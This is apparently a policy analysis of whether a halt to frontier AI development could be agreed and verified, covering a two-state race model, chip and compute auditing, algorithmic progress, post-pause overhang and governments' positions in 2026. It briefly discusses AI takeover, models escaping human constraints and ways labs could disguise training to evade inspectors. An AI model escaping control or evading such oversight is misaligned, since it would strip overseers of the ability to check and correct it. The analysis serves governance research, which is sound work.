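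AI more competent than any human expert could arrive before the EU has to review the AI Act as a whole, in August 2029. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked two forecasters how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce such AI before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Even Ege Erdil, who expects full automation to take until about 2040, put it at around 20%.

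## Whether a halt could be agreed, checked and kept

Even if a government refuses to make that bet, halting on its own might not make anyone safer. If developers abroad continue, or developers at home quickly make up the lost time after the halt, the share of the risk that a delay removes (r in the earlier formula) could be close to zero.

The developer in the recurring example believed that a competitor was about to let its own model train a successor. Suppose the two companies face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each would most like to go ahead alone. Its second choice is that both wait, its third is that both go ahead, and its last is that it waits alone. Going ahead is then the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both go ahead, although each would have preferred that both wait.

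Critics of a halt apply the same reasoning to countries, above all the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The paper replies that the prisoner's dilemma is only one of the games the two countries might be playing. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but anyone can check the arithmetic in the paper's model.

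### A model of two rival states

In the model, each of two states chooses to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If the winner keeps control of its superintelligence, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. C can be larger than 1, because extinction could be far worse than victory is good.

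A state that pauses takes every precaution and never loses control. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, but it also makes a state more likely to win. How much more likely depends on the gap in capability between the two states and on σ, which stands for uncertainty about the technology. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

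where s is the probability that the state would keep control of a superintelligence it built (1 if it pauses, 0.85 if it races) and s′ is the same probability for its rival.

If two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. When C is 3, racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.33. Pausing together is worth 0.50 to each state, so neither gains by breaking the pause.

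| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Racing alone | Pausing alone | Both race | A state's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

The first row is the prisoner's dilemma. In the second row, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. The boundaries between the three cases are at C = 1.59 and C = 8.86.

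These values of C are easier to judge as gambles. When W is 1, a government with a C of 3 would accept at most a 25% chance of catastrophe to turn a guaranteed safe loss into a win. The two boundaries correspond to chances of 39% and 10%. Someone who applied Aaronson's 2% limit to this gamble would have a C of 49 and would pause even if the rival raced.

The game changes if one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. At C = 3, the leader does best to pause even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The state behind does best to race, because it has little chance of winning otherwise.

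### Assumptions that carry the result

The most important assumption is that a pause removes all the risk and that somebody then builds superintelligence safely. If a pause slowed a state down just as much but reduced the risk only from 15% to 10%, pausing together would be worth 0.15 to each state at C = 3 and racing alone 0.27, so both would race. The case for a moratorium therefore depends on how much researchers could reduce the risk during it.

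A permanent ban is a different game because neither state wins the race. A state that broke the ban would be certain to build AGI first, and its expected payoff would be 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40. Both states would keep to the ban only if each valued the existing balance of power at more than 0.40.

The two boundaries also depend on the other settings. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.76 and 2.16, so a state with a C of 3 would pause whatever its rival did. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers them to 0.81 and 5.91. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. They treat each country as a single decision-maker, although a president facing an election may care more about next year's economy than about a catastrophe in ten years.

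They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing polls, summits and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than they suggest.

In the middle case, each state should do what the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. With the numbers in the table, a state with C = 3 should pause if it is at least 48% confident that its rival is pausing, while a state with C = 2 needs to be at least 79% confident. Inspections could provide that confidence, so they matter most to governments that are worried about AI but not worried enough to pause alone.

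### Checking chips, data centres and research

Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft agreement discussed earlier, relies heavily on this. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips, new ones would be tracked from the factory, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to data centres.

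| Method | What it can show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Who received new chips | Chips sold before tracking began, and later smuggling |
| Monitoring electricity use | Where large data centres are | Small clusters, and what any cluster is computing |
| Inspectors and devices inside data centres | Whether chips are training a model or serving users | Unregistered sites, and training disguised as ordinary use |
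| Audits of company records | How much computation goes to each kind of work | Work that the company mislabels or leaves out |
| Surprise inspections, interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and forbidden research | Small groups whose members stay silent |

Training can be hard to distinguish from use. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its computing time attempting tasks, which can look much like serving customers. An inspector may have to check whether the results are used to update the model.

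Company records could help check compliance. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computation among customers, safety work and making models more capable, and that independent auditors check the figures. In a technical supplement, Dean and Larsen argue that companies determined to cheat could defeat the basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computation, a company allowed to use 15% for capability research might actually be using 21%.

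Auditors also need a definition of capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to define perfectly and would rather include too much research than too little. They treat work that uses very little computation as negligible, but the draft agreement is stricter about such work.

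Checking a narrow agreement that only prohibited models from training their successors would depend almost entirely on records and interviews, because the data centre would look the same from outside whether people or models were running the training.

### When better algorithms shrink the training run

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave critics of chip-based verification new evidence on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

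According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations can therefore miss highly capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

The draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundred times lower than the figure Kaplan gave, so his numbers do not show that current frontier training would fall below it. The worry is about later years. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and somebody wants to train it secretly over six months. The table uses the same rough assumptions about chips as before, and the draft's estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

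| Operations needed | H100s for a six-month run | Cost of the chips | Years until 10²⁶ shrinks to this if the requirement falls threefold a year | Years if it falls 1.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 16,000 | $500 million | 0 | 0 |
| 10²⁵ | 1,600 | $50 million | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 160 | $5 million | 4.2 | 8.7 |

Sixteen thousand chips need a data centre that draws roughly 20 megawatts, but the electricity use of 160 chips would hardly stand out in an ordinary factory. A halt enforced only through chips might therefore work for several years and then fail fairly suddenly, and slowing algorithmic research would make it last longer.

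Limits on computation would slow this research too, because it depends on experiments. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

In one of Larsen and Dean's examples, a company uses 64% of its computation for capability research. If it cut that to 15% and nothing else changed, its software would improve at about half the previous rate, by Tadepalli's formula. AI that more than tripled the company's research labour would cancel the effect. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover,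 and would use the year to set up something more durable.

Many improvements also work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run four times as efficient. People limited to small runs would struggle to discover such methods and would gain less from them, so the required computation might fall more slowly during a halt than it does now.

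Regulators could also limit a measure that tracks a model's ability more closely than computation does. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A better algorithm lowers the loss even with the same amount of computation, so this limit would cover some progress that a computing threshold does not. But it would not cover improvements from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. An inspector would also need access to the company's own measurements.

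### How quickly others could catch up

Anyone with suitable hardware can download and modify an open-weight model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used benchmark scores to measure how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open one. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on task length to estimate a gap of about 4.4 months.

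The leading American companies would lose their lead in a few months if they stopped alone and others kept up their pace. Scher and colleagues made a similar estimate in 2025, that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China paused too, developers elsewhere might take a couple of years to catch up.

These figures may understate the real gap, because companies may have stronger models that they have not released. Followers learn from the leaders' published methods and from their models' answers, so they might slow down if the leaders stopped. Matching an existing model is probably easier than being the first to build a better one. The gap is good evidence that a country that halted alone would quickly lose its lead, but weaker evidence that the rest of the world would then continue at the same speed.

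### The jump when a pause ends

Another objection is that the progress a pause holds back would arrive all at once when the pause ends. Suppose a two-year pause covers only large training runs. Companies keep buying chips and researchers keep finding better methods, and each triples the effective computation available every year. The first runs after the pause could then use 3² × 3² = 81 times as much effective computation as the last runs before it. People call this accumulated potential an overhang.

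The assumption about chips is not extreme. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A pause might reduce this growth, since companies would have less reason to buy chips for training, but they would still need chips to serve customers.

Without the pause, developers would have made the same 81-fold increase in smaller steps. The pause therefore would not make AI more capable by that date than it would otherwise have been. It would remove the intermediate models that adaptive regulators hope to learn from. Whether that loss outweighs two extra years of preparation depends on how much safety researchers can learn without more capable models to study.

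Supporters of a halt reply that the restrictions can cover both chips and ideas, as they do in the draft agreement. If the restrictions cut yearly growth in computing to 1.5-fold and yearly gains from algorithms to 1.3-fold, the jump after two years would be about 3.8-fold instead of 81-fold.

Regulators could also reopen development gradually. In the first example, algorithms would have become nine times as efficient, so the first permitted runs could be a ninth of their old size. If regulators then tripled the limit every four months, the 81-fold increase would take 16 months. Gradual reopening answers the objection while the agreement holds, but if the agreement collapsed, whoever left first could use the whole overhang.

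### Where governments stood in December 2026

*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in September, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the idea but did not help work out the details. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that people could lose control of AI, and asked for international cooperation on safety standards. *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026) notes that both their companies had released new models in the week after first calling for a slower pace.

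The industry is also divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed.

The day before the Security Council meeting, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. He said the country was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead. In the game-theoretic model, a large lead gives a government reason to pause only if it takes the danger seriously, and Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax". His agreement with technology executives that month relied mainly on self-regulation.

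Chinese officials have sounded more worried. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards. Neither statement proposed a halt or offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

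Other governments have mostly asked for oversight. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Such methods would be useful for a halt, though Guterres did not ask for one.

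France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Developers who signed it promised to maintain ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the call sets no shared risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

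Published lists of the Paris declaration's signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Japan's Sakana AI. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Japan's prime minister had not signed. Of the two texts, only the Dutch one lists verification among the urgent priorities.

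### What would make a halt impossible

Trump's rejection and the missing signatures on the Paris Call show that a halt lacked support among leaders in late 2026, but that could change after an election or a serious accident. AI companies had changed their position within the year. Stokel-Walker notes that they used to ask for regulation that would not slow them down.

A halt is impossible only if it would fail even when the governments that matter wanted it. Some kinds of halt would fail even then. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a halt cannot take AI back below the level of the best open models. A halt that relies only on chip controls also cannot last indefinitely if algorithms keep improving. Neither limit rules out stopping the largest training runs for several years, if the United States and China both enforced the halt and pressured everyone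 else to comply. Most leading developers are in those two countries, and for now inspectors would be looking for thousands of chips.

A halt that is feasible but unpopular now could become impossible by the time governments want it. Scher and colleagues warn that as an agreement is delayed, chips will spread and AI may start to improve itself quickly, and that some developments could make verification unworkable. If the computation needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, then after about two years inspectors would have to find groups of chips as small as 1,600, rather than 16,000.
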